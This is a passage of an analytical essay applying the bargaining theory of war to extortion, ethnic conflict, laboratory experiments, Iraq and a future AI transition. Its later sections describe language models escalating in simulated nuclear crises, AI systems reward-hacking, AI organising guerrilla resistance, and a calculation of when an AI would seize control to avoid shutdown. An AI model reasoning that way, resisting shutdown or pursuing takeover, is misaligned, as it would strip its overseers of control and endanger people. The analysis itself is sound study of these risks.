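Suppose each year matters half as much to both sides as the year before. By his formulas, each side spends 0.4 of a year's prize on arms every year, receives 0.5 and keeps 0.1, so all the years of peace together are worth 0.2 to it. If they fight instead, each spends 0.4 once and has an even chance of 0.8 a year forever, which is worth 0.4 after the cost of arms, so both would rather fight. They spend so much under peace because the alternative to each year's agreement is a war that would also decide who gets the prize in every later year.

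If each year mattered only a quarter as much as the one before, peace would be worth 0.31 and war 0.27, so the parties would settle. *On Trade and the Stability of (Armed) Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos 2019) reaches a similar conclusion for countries that trade. Armed peace is more stable when war is destructive and when the parties care less about the future, but large enough gains from trade can sustain it even when they care about the future a lot.

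A rule that gives stronger parties larger settlements can fail because staying armed is expensive, even when both sides know everything relevant. This result holds only if they cannot sign a lasting agreement to limit arms. With such an agreement, neither would need to keep spending on arms to protect its share.

### Payment for not destroying things

An actor can demand a share because it could win one by fighting, or because it threatens to do damage unless the other side pays. Only the first demand is based on what the actor could expect from war. Suppose a party has no chance of winning any of the prize, but could do damage worth 0.3 to the dominant party while losing 0.05 itself. If the dominant party refused to pay, carrying out the threat would leave the weaker party 0.05 worse off, so its smallest acceptable share is zero. The dominant party might still pay up to 0.3 if it believed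 the threat.

The running example contains both kinds of demand. The weaker party can claim 0.2 because it expects that much from war. Anything it gets above that, up to 0.4, is a concession the stronger party makes to avoid war, like the extra it was willing to concede because of the missiles.

Commitments can blur this distinction. Suppose the threatener, like Schelling's house buyer, makes an enforceable bet that it will forfeit 0.1 unless the dominant party pays it 0.1 or it does the damage. It would now rather do the damage than back down, and it will sincerely refuse any payment below 0.05. Paying every sincere minimum would reward the bet, but paying only what an actor could win by fighting would not.

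In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill explain why this matters for compromise between groups with different values. The essay is about whether trade between them could produce a very good future after advanced AI arrives, and Moorhouse and MacAskill are hopeful about many of these trades. For instance, people with ordinary tastes might take the Milky Way while people who want as much happiness as possible take the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they want.

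Threats could undo these gains. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without her. Forethought gives an example in which people use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst possible threats. If bad things count as much as good ones, the future loses only two percentage points of its value. If they count a hundred times as much, the harm outweighs all the good done with the other 99%. Even threats that nobody carries out could do harm, because people with better values may be less willing to make threats and could lose most of their resources to those who do.

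These figures show how much damage threats could do, not how likely threats are. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not looked into the subject deeply and that little public writing on it exists, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

One reply is to refuse extortion as a policy. If the threatener above demands 0.1 and would carry out its threat when refused, it gains 0.1 if the dominant party pays and loses 0.05 if it doesn't. The threat is worth making only if the chance of payment is above one in three, so a party with a firm reputation for refusing will receive few such threats. Skaperdas notes that going to court similarly deters people who sue only to extract a settlement.

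A policy of refusing extortion is hard to keep, because once the dominant party faces a credible threat, paying 0.1 is better than suffering damage worth 0.3. The dominant party must also tell extortion from a real willingness to fight. If it refuses everyone who threatens force, it will go to war with parties it should have paid. It can reduce this danger by still offering what it thinks each party could win by fighting and refusing only the excess, but it often doesn't know a party's minimum.

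The parties could also agree to ban threats. Everyone who fears being a victim has some reason to sign, but groups that expect to be good at extortion have a reason not to. Forethought doubts that a ban would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. Most legal systems already punish blackmail and threats of violence, but they do not rule out threats to destroy what someone else values. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as a sign that it may be hard to define objectively which threats to ban. Banning particular acts that nobody wants for their own sake, such as torturing animals to put pressure on someone, seems easier than banning threats in general.

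### Does conceding to one group invite others?

A government with several discontented minorities may worry that a concession to one will encourage the others to make demands. In the running example, fighting the weaker party leaves the stronger one 0.2 worse off than conceding the weaker party's minimum. Fighting is still the better choice if a concession would bring five further demands of 0.05 each, a total of 0.25, and a war would prevent them.

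Fighting one group can deter others only if they are unsure how willing the government is to fight. If they already knew, they would learn nothing from its treatment of the first group. The government must also expect further challengers, and those challengers must be able to see what it does and consider their own case similar.

In *Building Reputation*, Walter (2006) tested whether governments refuse separatist demands to deter later ones, using movements between 1956 and 2002. Governments were significantly less likely to accommodate a challenger when their country contained more ethnic groups and when the land that might later be disputed was more valuable. Those that refused one challenge were also less likely to face a second or third. In a case study of Indonesia in *Reputation and Civil War*, Walter argues that Jakarta fought in East Timor and Aceh to show its other minorities that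 they would suffer if they tried to secede.

Later researchers have disputed the pattern. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, collected data on 464 self-determination movements between 1945 and 2012, more than twice as many as in earlier datasets, which they say included too many violent and highly mobilised movements. With the broader data, they found no support for the claim that governments refuse concessions because they expect more challengers.

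Bormann and Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, studied whether groups rebel after seeing another group win a concession, using data on 723 ethnic groups in 120 states between 1946 and 2013. When a government granted autonomy to a group that had fought for it, groups with neither autonomy nor a place in the government became more likely to rebel. Their yearly risk of rebelling rose by more than 2.5 percentage points at first, and the increase almost disappeared after ten years.

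Autonomy that governments granted without a war had no such visible effect, but this estimate is imprecise. The evidence that the two kinds of concession differ is therefore weaker than the evidence that concessions after fighting are risky. Governments that concede after a war may also be weak in ways that make rebellion more likely whatever they concede, although Bormann and Savun control for some signs of weakness, such as other wars in progress.

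The two later studies are compatible, because other groups may learn from a government's concessions even if governments don't plan for it. Together they give little support to fighting the first challenger as a general policy. They suggest that a government should settle before fighting starts, so that other groups don't learn that rebellion wins concessions.

Bormann and Savun illustrate this with India. In the 1950s, Nehru's government granted linguistic states only to movements that renounced violence, and no organised armed conflict followed among them. In the late 1960s, Indira Gandhi began to negotiate with extremists, and violent movements for autonomy spread through the north-east. In 1989, a Bodo rebel leader said his group had chosen violence because the government negotiated "only with those groups that show their force".

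## Do actors offered too little fight in practice?

The Bodo leader's remark is one man's account of one rebellion. To test the general claim that parties fight when they receive less than their minimum, a researcher needs to know the minimum, the offer and the response. An experimenter sets the odds and costs of fighting, and so knows what the minimum should be. Historians of real wars know the response and sometimes the offer, but they have to guess the minimum.

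### Students who turned down more than they could win

Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, had 104 students at an American university compete in pairs for a prize of 60 experimental francs, worth $2. Each student chose how much to spend, and their chance of winning equalled their share of the pair's total spending, as in Skaperdas's model. Two students who care only about money should each spend 15 francs and can then expect to gain 15, a quarter of the prize.

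In one version, 36 of the students could settle before the contest. One student in each pair offered the other a payment to give up the contest, and a student who accepted could not back out. In theory, the first student should offer 15 and keep 45, and the second should accept.

The actual offers were far more generous, averaging 26.2, but the other students still refused 175 of the 540. The average refused offer was 23.3. After a refusal, the pairs spent so heavily on the contest that each student was left with only 3.5 on average. As a share of the prize, the average refused offer was 0.39, while the war payoff should have been 0.25 and turned out to be about 0.06. The students played 30 rounds, each with a randomly chosen partner, and most behaved much the same at the end as at the start.

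In another version, the payment was not binding, so the second student could take the money and fight anyway. The table shows how often students accepted offers of different sizes in each version, and how often a non-binding offer prevented the contest.

| Offer, out of 60 | Accepted when binding | Accepted when not binding | Contest avoided when not binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 17% | 66% | 9% |
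| 20 to 40 | 69% | 96% | 33% |
| 40 to 60 | 100% | 100% | 46% |

The theory correctly predicts that larger offers bring more peace, but it is wrong about how large they need to be. If everyone's minimum were 15, acceptance would jump to 100% at an offer of 15. Acceptance instead rises gradually, as it would if people had different minimums and many wanted more than a third of the prize.

Students offered a positive non-binding payment 68.5% of the time, even though a selfish recipient would always take the money and then fight. Of the 540 pairs, 78 avoided the contest. The pairs that did fight spent about 24 each, compared with 29.3 when no payment was possible, so non-binding payments seem to have made the fighting less intense.

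Recipients also refused 43 of the 370 positive non-binding offers, although accepting would have cost them nothing and left them free to fight. Kimbrough and Sheremeta think many of these refusals were meant to tell the other player that a larger sum would have persuaded them not to fight. Some students also refused offers of zero. Since accepting and refusing zero pay the same, those refusals can only have expressed displeasure. The students who refused zero then spent 25.3 on the contest, compared with 23.5 for those who accepted it.

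### Why refuse a good offer?

Kimbrough and Sheremeta compare these refusals with behaviour in the ultimatum game. One person proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The second person's reservation value is zero, so they should accept any positive offer. Yet people have refused small offers in many repetitions of the game, and researchers still disagree about why.

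One explanation is that people resent an unequal share or the person who proposes it. In a study by Hoffman and colleagues that Kimbrough and Sheremeta cite, people who had earned the right to make the proposal offered less and were refused less often. In the contest experiment, the student who made the offer was chosen at random, so the second student may have seen no reason why the first should get more.

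Another explanation is that people enjoy winning. In earlier experiments by Sheremeta, subjects spent money on contests for a prize worth nothing. In an auction devised by the economist Martin Shubik, people often bid more than a dollar for a dollar.

Resentment makes a settlement worth less, while a love of winning makes fighting worth more. One result in the contest experiment supports the second explanation. When payments were binding, students who made low offers in one role tended to refuse more offers in the other (the correlation was −0.38). If they had refused because they cared about fair division for its own sake, they would presumably have made higher offers. The result is also consistent with people resenting unfairness only when they are its victims.

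Resentment is easy to add to the running example. Suppose that the weaker party finds any share below half humiliating, and that each unit it falls short of half feels as bad as losing a unit of the prize. A share of x is then worth x − (0.5 − x) to it. Its war payoff is still 0.2, but its smallest acceptable share rises from 0.2 to 0.35, because

0.35 − (0.5 − 0.35) = 0.2.

The stronger party will concede up to 0.4, so a peaceful settlement is still possible. But an offer of 0.25, which would have kept the peace before, now leads to war. If the weaker party minds the shortfall more than twice as much as a material loss, the smallest share it will accept rises above 0.4 and the bargaining range disappears.

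The smallest share the party will accept depends on what it thinks it deserves. If it compares its share with its 0.3 chance of winning instead of with half, the same resentment raises its floor only to 0.25. Its floor would never rise above 0.3, however resentful it was, because at 0.3 it would no longer feel cheated. A stronger party can therefore avoid a fight with a smaller offer if it persuades its opponent that a fair share is one that matches strength.

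Resentment can also lead a party to fight when it is too weak to gain by fighting. The party that valued war at −0.15 would have settled for a share of zero. If it measures its share against half, a share of zero is worth −0.5 to it, so it will fight unless the dominant party offers it 0.175. Like the persecution considered earlier, the insult makes exclusion worse than nothing.

These calculations assume that a party minds accepting a small share but doesn't mind ending up with nothing after a fight. That assumption fits the ultimatum game, where people choose nothing over a small share, but it fits the contest experiment less well. A student who refuses 0.39 when fighting is worth 0.25 has to mind each unit of shortfall about 1.2 times as much as an equal material loss. If students expected only the 0.06 that they actually got, they had to mind it about 3 times as much. It seems more likely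 that many of them expected to do better than average in the contest, liked winning, or both.

### Offers from a mediator

If students refused mainly because they resented the person who made the offer, they should refuse a neutral proposal less often. Herbst, Konrad and Morath (2015), in *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict*, tested such proposals with 288 students in Munich. In one arrangement the laboratory proposed a division, and the players fought if either refused. In the other, the players named their own shares, as in Nash's bargaining game, and fought if their demands were incompatible.

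The prize was 549 points, and fighting again meant spending on a contest. The experimenters made one player stronger by charging the two players different prices per unit of effort. The prices were 4 and 5 in the nearly equal version and 2 and 7 in the unequal version. The weaker player's war payoff should have been 0.20 of the prize in the nearly equal version and 0.05 in the unequal one.

| | Nearly equal players | Unequal players |
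|---|---|---|
| Weaker player's war payoff | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Share the laboratory proposed for the weaker player | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Conflicts after the laboratory's proposal | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Conflicts when players named their own shares | 26.9% | 53.2% |

The laboratory's proposal split the savings from peace equally, so both players should have accepted it every time, but they fought about a third of the time. Either player could cause a fight by refusing, so each refused about one proposal in five if their decisions were independent. That is lower than the refusal rate in the American experiment. Players may take less offence at a neutral proposal, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

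The weaker player triggered the conflicts more often. In the unequal version, that player turned down more than four times what fighting should have been worth. Herbst and colleagues suggest that the weaker players cared about finishing ahead. Accepting 0.22 guarantees finishing behind, while fighting loses money on average but gives the weaker player a chance of finishing ahead. Biologists have described a similar "desperado effect" in animals, in which an animal that always gives in to stronger rivals always loses, so it may as well risk a fight. The theory of war payoffs leaves out this motive, which is strongest in the party with the least to gain by fighting.

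Unequal strength roughly doubled the risk of conflict when the players named their own shares, but had no significant effect when the laboratory proposed the division. Equal players can coordinate on an even split without talking to each other, but unequal players have no such obvious meeting point because the stronger player can expect more than half from fighting. When unequal players did reach agreement, the weaker one often received almost all the savings from peace. Its share was then close to 0.4, the most the stronger player should have conceded, although 0.05 should have been enough to keep it from fighting.

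Other experiments also find that people favor an even split. Herbst and colleagues report that when Anbarci and Feltovich changed what players would receive if bargaining failed, the players adjusted their demands less than theory predicts because they stayed close to half. Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) studied allies who had beaten a common enemy and then had to share the winnings. Two allies of equal strength fought each other 24% of the time when the peaceful division was even and 55% when it was 70 to 30. Letting them declare beforehand that they would not attack each other did not make peace more likely. Their shared victory may have strengthened the feeling that each deserved half, so the result may not apply to strangers.

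People may accept an unequal result more readily if chance produces it. That would help Powell's proposal to draw lots, whose weakness is that the loser can still fight. In an experiment by Sheremeta and other colleagues, being able to use a random device prevented some conflicts between fairly equal players and reduced conflict between clearly unequal ones. In another experiment, Sheremeta and others found that people often avoided conflict by committing to the outcome of such a procedure, even without a binding contract. Groups that had paid to take part were better at keeping to the result than groups that could take part for free. So a party that ends up with nothing does not always fight, even when fighting would give it more, and how it came to have nothing seems to matter.

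### Offers that cannot be large enough

An actor may refuse an offer because power is shifting, not out of pride. In Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future*, such a shift can make even an offer of the whole prize too small. Two players divide a prize of 1 in each period. The player who makes the offers wins a war with probability 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 in every later one. War reduces each player's payoff by 0.2, and the winner keeps the whole prize for as long as the game lasts.

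Suppose the game has a 70% chance of continuing after each period. The declining player can expect 0.7/0.3 − 0.2, or about 2.13, from fighting at once. If it accepts the whole prize in the first period, it gets 1 now but only about 0.24 in each later period, once it is weaker, for a total of about 1.56. It should therefore refuse any first-period offer and fight. If the game has only a 30% chance of continuing, the later periods matter much less, and a first-period offer of 0.73 should be enough to prevent a fight.

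Tingley recruited 72 students, assigned half to each version, and had them play through the whole set of opponents twice. The first time through, declining players refused about the same share of first offers in both versions (54% and 55%). The second time, they refused 63% when the game was likely to last and 51% when it wasn't, which is weak evidence by itself (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test). The gap is much clearer among offers of at least 0.7, where they refused 61% against 35%.

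The 51% needs explaining, because in the short game every first offer should have succeeded. The average offer there was 0.63, below the 0.73 that the declining player needed, so many players were offered too little. Offers had risen from 0.56 in the first set, perhaps because the players making them were slowly learning how much they had to offer. Offers below half were rare, and almost everyone refused them. After the experiment, Tingley asked the students for the smallest offer they would have accepted, and they named higher figures in the longer game. An experimenter can expect honest answers to this question because nobody gains by bluffing once the game is over.

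In two other experiments, too, the inability to make binding promises about the future was a serious obstacle to settlement. McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, found that people chose a risky conflict more often as the future became more important, as Skaperdas's repeated model implies. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tested Fearon's two main causes of war, commitment problems and private information, separately. Conflict became much more common when players could not commit themselves to a division. When power was going to shift, adding private information made no significant difference.

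Quek's second result gives limited support to Powell's emphasis on commitment problems. If a shift in power already makes most bargains fail, hidden information can cause few additional failures. The result does not show how often hidden information causes conflict when power is stable. Quek also compared the laboratory results with Japan's decisions on the eve of the Pacific War and found them consistent.

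### What small stakes leave out

Refusing an offer cost little in all these experiments, so pride was cheap to indulge. A student who turned down 23.3 francs gave up 78 cents, and the experimenters paid for only five of the 30 rounds. The students in Kimbrough and Sheremeta's experiment took home between $15.75 and $26.75, including a $20 participation fee. In the Munich experiment, the weaker player's 122 points were worth €2.44.

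Experiments with small stakes can test the logic of the models, because a model of war depends on the relative size of the payoffs, not their absolute size. But small stakes make it much harder to estimate how much pride raises the smallest settlement a real actor will accept. If avoiding an insult is worth a fixed sum, such as a few dollars, pride will hardly affect a dispute over a province. If that value grows with the prize, as in the calculation above, pride will matter just as much between states. National humiliation plausibly grows with the stakes, but experiments with a $2 prize cannot show whether it does.

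The subjects were also students who decided alone and bore their own losses. A ruler often decides for others, so refusing an offer hurts him less. But governments have advisers, time to think and a strong reason to check whether pride is worth the losses. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

### Ethnic groups without a share of power

Civil wars provide a real-world case close to the dominant party's choice, because governments decide which ethnic groups share power. In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) used data on politically relevant ethnic groups around the world from 1946 to 2005, including each group's access to central state power. Groups were more likely to fight the government the more completely it excluded them. They were also more likely to fight if they had recently lost power, could mobilise more people, or had fought before.

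Each of these results has a counterpart in the theory. Exclusion lowers the share a group holds, and the capacity to mobilise raises its chance of winning. A group that has just lost power probably still has much of its old strength, including officers, money and contacts. Powell would call such a group dissatisfied because its share no longer matches its strength.

The results also fit explanations that involve no calculation. A group that has just fallen from power may be driven more by anger than by any estimate of its chances. Most excluded groups are at peace in any given year. This could be because their cost of fighting exceeds their chance of winning or because they have not managed to organise, and it is hard to tell which from the data.

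Some governments offer a group autonomy in its own region instead of a share of central power. In *Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict*, Cederman, Hug, Schädel and Wucherpfennig (2015) found that autonomy reduced the risk of conflict where a group had not fought before. After a war, autonomy alone could be "too little, too late", though it could still help if the group also received a share of central power. Bormann and Savun similarly found that, for other groups, concessions made after fighting looked riskier than those made before it.

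Under the theory, the smallest settlement a group will accept could be higher after a war. Fighting gives the group weapons and experienced soldiers, so its chance of winning may rise. It has also seen the government use force, so it may trust promises less and need larger ones. A place in the central government could reduce this distrust by giving the group some means of noticing and resisting a broken promise.

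### Which groups do governments exclude?

Comparing excluded groups with included ones can mislead because governments do not exclude groups at random. They exclude some because they fear them, and may refuse them concessions to deter other separatists. This can bias the comparison in either direction.

Suppose a government faces 100 groups. Twenty are strong enough to rebel if they are excluded from power, and the other 80 would never rebel. The government knows this, so it includes the 20, excludes the 80, and faces no rebellion. A researcher who compared the two sets of groups would conclude that exclusion made no difference, although excluding the 20 would have started 20 wars.

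Suppose instead that ten groups would rebel whatever they received, and the government excludes them for this reason. All the rebels then come from excluded groups, so the researcher would conclude that exclusion is very dangerous, although it caused none of the wars.

The theory predicts the first kind of error when a government understands the odds, since it would concede most to those who could hurt it. Fear, prejudice and the danger of a coup make the second more likely. Bringing a strong group into the army or the cabinet makes it easier for that group to overthrow the ruler, so he may exclude it even though he expects a rebellion. Because both errors happen, the size of the measured effect of exclusion is less reliable than its direction.

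In their study of autonomy, Cederman and colleagues used colonial history to try to get around the problem. French colonial rule was decentralised much less often than British rule, so former French and British colonies inherited different amounts of autonomy for reasons that had little to do with how rebellious each group was at independence. With this method, autonomy looked more effective than in a simple comparison, which suggests that governments tend to grant it to the groups most likely to cause trouble. The method works only if British and French rule did not affect later conflict in other ways. That is a demanding assumption, since the two empires also left behind different laws, schools, armies and relations with the former ruler.

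### Power and benefits among states

War between states should be most likely where one side's share of the benefits lags behind its power. Reed, Clark, Nordstrom and Hwang (2008) tested this in *War, Power, and Bargaining* by examining both the balance of power and the distribution of benefits between pairs of states.

Any such test needs an estimate of each state's chance of winning. Researchers usually use the capability ratio, one state's share of the pair's combined material resources, such as soldiers, military spending and steel production. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio predicts who wins military disputes barely better than guessing. They then trained machine-learning models on the same underlying data to produce a measure that predicted the outcomes far better.

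Carroll and Kenkel repeated the earlier test with this new measure. They found that conflict was always most likely when the state with the smaller share of benefits was much more powerful than the other, which differs from the original conclusion. The corrected result is closer to what Powell's model implies, because such a state has the most to gain by fighting.

This is encouraging for the theory, but it also shows how easily a poor estimate of p can produce a wrong answer. The better measure is limited too, because it is fitted to disputes that took place, and states with a clear disadvantage mostly avoid disputes or settle them quietly. The disputes on record may therefore be unusually close, or unusual in some other way, and a measure that predicts them well may do worse for pairs of states that have never fought.

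None of these studies observes a reservation value. A peaceful settlement shows at most that each side's minimum was no higher than what it received. A war after an offer of 0.2 suggests that the other side's minimum was above 0.2, if that side believed the offer and it was final rather than an opening bid. Diplomats often keep such details secret, and memoirs are unreliable about them. Researchers can therefore test whether war becomes more likely when the theory predicts it should, but they can rarely work out how much would have been enough to prevent war in a particular case.

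Explaining why a party refused a generous offer requires evidence besides the refusal itself. Without it, a defender of the theory can always suppose that the party valued the prize more, or feared the war less, than anyone thought, which may be true but explains nothing.

### The Iraq war

Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, found that bargaining theory explains part of what happened in the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 but leaves a good deal unexplained.

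The theory usually describes two sides, but Saddam Hussein also had to consider Iran and his enemies at home. He had no significant stock of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but he did not want Iran or his domestic enemies to be sure of that. A signal that would have reassured Washington could have encouraged Tehran. The theory also tends to treat war as finished once somebody wins, but the largest American costs came from trying to govern Iraq afterwards, and American leaders had given them little weight. Lake also criticised the treatment of each state as a single actor with one set of interests. Leaders on both sides also held on to beliefs that the available evidence should have led them to doubt. Lake concluded that scholars need a more behavioural theory of war that deals with how people actually make such judgements.

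Defenders of the bargaining model can answer much of this criticism with existing tools. Jackson and Morelli's work on biased leaders does not treat the state as a single actor. The bargaining model could include Iran as a cost to Saddam of any honest disclosure. A leader who ignores the costs of occupation underestimates c, the cost of war, so he overestimates his payoff from fighting and demands more. The dispute also involved a commitment problem, because Iraq could not easily promise never to rebuild its weapons programmes once the inspectors had left and the pressure had eased.

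The answer is weakest on self-deception. Fearon allowed that bounded rationality might explain disagreements about strength better than private information does, and this seems to describe Iraq well. But a theory that allows for any mistake can explain any war, so to regain its explanatory force it would have to predict which mistakes leaders tend to make, which is roughly what Lake asked for.

On 17 March 2003, President Bush made the final American demand, giving Saddam and his sons 48 hours to leave the country. This was close to an offer of nothing. Saddam had a tiny chance of winning, and in theory a party in that position accepts nothing if fighting would do it enough harm. But he seems to have doubted that the Americans would go as far as Baghdad, and exile would have left him at the mercy of many enemies. Either reason could have made refusal reasonable from his point of view. Since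 nobody can measure how much each contributed, his refusal isn't evidence for or against the theory.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 matches totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models chose one of 30 actions, ranging from total surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to all-out nuclear attack, without seeing the other's choice. They also announced what they intended to do, but the announcement did not have to be true.

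No model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even when it was losing badly. At most, models reduced the level of violence. Threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. If this behavior reflects the models' reservation values, their minimums were so high that no settlement could satisfy both sides.

The game is weak evidence for that reading. A student who refused an offer gave up at least a few cents, but a model that launched a nuclear strike lost nothing outside the story. The instructions also shaped the models' roles. Payne based the two states loosely on the Cold War and gave one of them a leader who tolerated risk. In some scenarios, allies might defect if a state backed down, and in others the regime's survival was at stake. Every match had a winner, most by knockout, so a model may have thought its task was to win a contest rather than to get a good enough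 share of something.

The results changed sharply when the matches had a deadline. Claude won all its matches without a deadline and a third of them with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. Payne describes how GPT-5.2 went from apparent passivity to a willingness to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. Such a complete reversal suggests that much of a model's behaviour came from the scenario rather than from a stable minimum acceptable settlement of its own, although a deadline might change the tactics even of a model that had one.

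Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the scenario was presented. These results are a reason to test a language model carefully before letting it advise on a real crisis. They are much weaker evidence about what an AI system with its own aims would accept, because a model playing a president chooses what suits the character and does not bear the character's losses.

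## After an AI transition, what would set each side's chance of winning and cost of fighting?

The smallest share a party will accept depends on its chance of winning and its cost of fighting. Governments usually estimate both from past wars, which would be a poor guide after an AI transition, the period in which AI systems come to do most economic, scientific and military work. Nobody can reliably estimate these two quantities for such a conflict, but researchers have argued about what would raise or lower them.

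### Who might be bargaining

States are the most obvious parties, above all the United States and China, which lead in AI development. Companies matter because they build the systems, though a rival government may not see them as separate from the state. According to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, a Go-playing program built by Google DeepMind, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American power. Groups with rival moral aims could also be parties, whether they run a state or have to work through one.

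AI systems might one day bargain for themselves. Goldstein has in mind systems that have human-level abilities and goals of their own, and that can anticipate other agents' decisions. Today's AI systems are not parties of this kind. Some knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), but none has an economy or an army with which to refuse a settlement.

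Future AI systems would not need a government to fight a war. Goldstein notes that most wars today are civil wars, and imagines AI systems inside existing states waging a guerrilla campaign with little coordination. They could also organise gradually, first going on strike against the companies that use them, then pooling money through digital currencies and paying for their own protection.

An AI system may weigh fighting against the risk of being shut down. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives an example in which an AI gains 1 in every period it keeps running and values each period at 99% of the one before. If people have a 1% chance of shutting it down each period, cooperating is worth about 50 to it. Taking control is worth 99 minus a one-off cost, so the AI fights if that cost is below about 49.

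This calculation assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt meant shutdown, the AI would need a chance of success above 51% even if the attempt cost nothing. If people had only a 0.1% chance of shutting it down in each period, cooperating would be worth about 91, and the AI would need a 92% chance of success. Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible with an AI that loses nothing by fighting. But a lower risk of shutdown makes fighting less attractive, so people could bargain by offering to reduce that risk, if they could make the promise credible.

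### Computing power, industry and growth

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines computing power, research progress and GDP into a measure of how far one state leads another. It uses this measure to set each state's chance of being first to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically useful thinking. In a war between AI-run forces, the same advantages would determine how many AI systems and weapons each side could deploy.

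It is much less clear how a lead in resources would turn into a chance of winning. Suppose the weaker party has 30% of the computing power and industry that matter, and its cost of fighting is 0.1. If its chance of winning equals its share of resources, as in Skaperdas's contests, it wins with probability 0.3 and its smallest acceptable share is 0.2. But better technology may count for more than its quantity suggests. If the odds of winning equal the square of the ratio between the two sides' resources, the weaker party's chance is about 0.16 and its smallest acceptable share about 0.06. If they equal the cube, its chance is about 0.07, which is less than its cost of fighting, so it would accept a share of zero rather than fight.

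Unequal growth can produce the same result from an equal start. If one side doubles its resources every year and the other triples its own, the slower side has 40% of the total after one year, 23% after three and 12% after five. Patell and Guest think a small early lead in AI might grow this way, because better AI helps its owner build the next generation.

Rendall and colleagues report some survey evidence for fast growth. In 2023, more than half of the AI experts surveyed thought there was at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. A rival could also quickly erase a lead by stealing secrets. Both points suggest that an advantage in research would turn into an advantage in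 war more slowly than research itself advances.

### A lead that makes resistance hopeless

Some writers expect the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Patell and Guest define as the ability to get its way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. A rival facing such a state would have almost no chance of winning, so any appreciable cost of fighting would reduce the smallest share it would accept to zero.

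Even a side that would almost certainly win may have no reason to attack if the loser could still do terrible damage. Like the missiles in the earlier example, a nuclear deterrent can protect what a weak state already holds. Suppose the weak state holds half the prize, and its retaliation would do damage worth 0.6 of the prize to the stronger side. With a 0.95 chance of winning, the stronger side would expect only 0.35 from attacking, which is less than the half it already holds, so it has no reason to attack as long as the threat is believable. If it found a way to cut the damage to 0.05, attacking would be worth 0.9, and the weak state could lose most of its half.

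The dispute over whether AI could give one side a decisive advantage is mostly about whether the other side could still retaliate. Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. They also report Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such systems, and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that a decisive advantage is possible. A state that fears losing its deterrent may still act before the question is settled.

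Goldstein's argument about war between people and AI excludes extreme inequality, which he compares to people stepping on anthills. In such cases, the stronger side's cost of conflict is close to zero and bargaining theory is no use. His argument covers a wide middle range of AI systems that are strong enough to threaten humanity but not strong enough to ignore it.

### Whether attack beats defence

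In the running example, the weaker party has the same chance of winning whoever attacks. Powell instead gives the attacker an advantage. Suppose the weaker party's chance is 0.3 + f if it strikes first and 0.3 − f if the other side does. Each side then compares a settlement with the war it could start. If fighting costs each side 0.1, this gives the following floors and ceilings.

| Advantage of striking first, f | Floor | Ceiling |
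|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (defence is easier) | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

In the last row, no division satisfies both sides. If war instead destroys a fifth of the prize, Powell's condition implies that no division satisfies both sides once f exceeds 0.125. A state that keeps negotiating gives up the advantage of a surprise attack and leaves that advantage to its opponent, so each round of negotiation weakens its position.

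AI could move f in either direction. Rendall and colleagues report warnings that it might favour attackers, for example by helping them design biological weapons. One side could also enter a crisis without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Other writers want to steer development towards technologies that help defenders, though Rendall and colleagues say more research is needed on whether anyone can do this. They also describe a first-strike problem between people and AI. People might fear that an AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI might expect them to shut it down, so each could have reason to act first even if both preferred to cooperate.

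### How much a war would destroy

The cost of fighting is measured relative to the value of the prize, so AI-driven growth could lower this relative cost by making the prize more valuable, even if war remained just as destructive. If the prize in the running example became worth ten times as much to both sides, the bargaining range would shrink to between 0.29 and 0.31. Some settlements would still be better than war for both sides, but a small misjudgement could put an offer outside that range.

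This effect depends on the damage not growing with the prize. Most of what rivals might eventually divide could lie in space, where a war on Earth would do it little damage, but a war that ended civilisation would leave nobody able to use it. Computing power is more exposed, because a large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, as Rendall and colleagues note, and a war over the island could wreck the factories that make it valuable.

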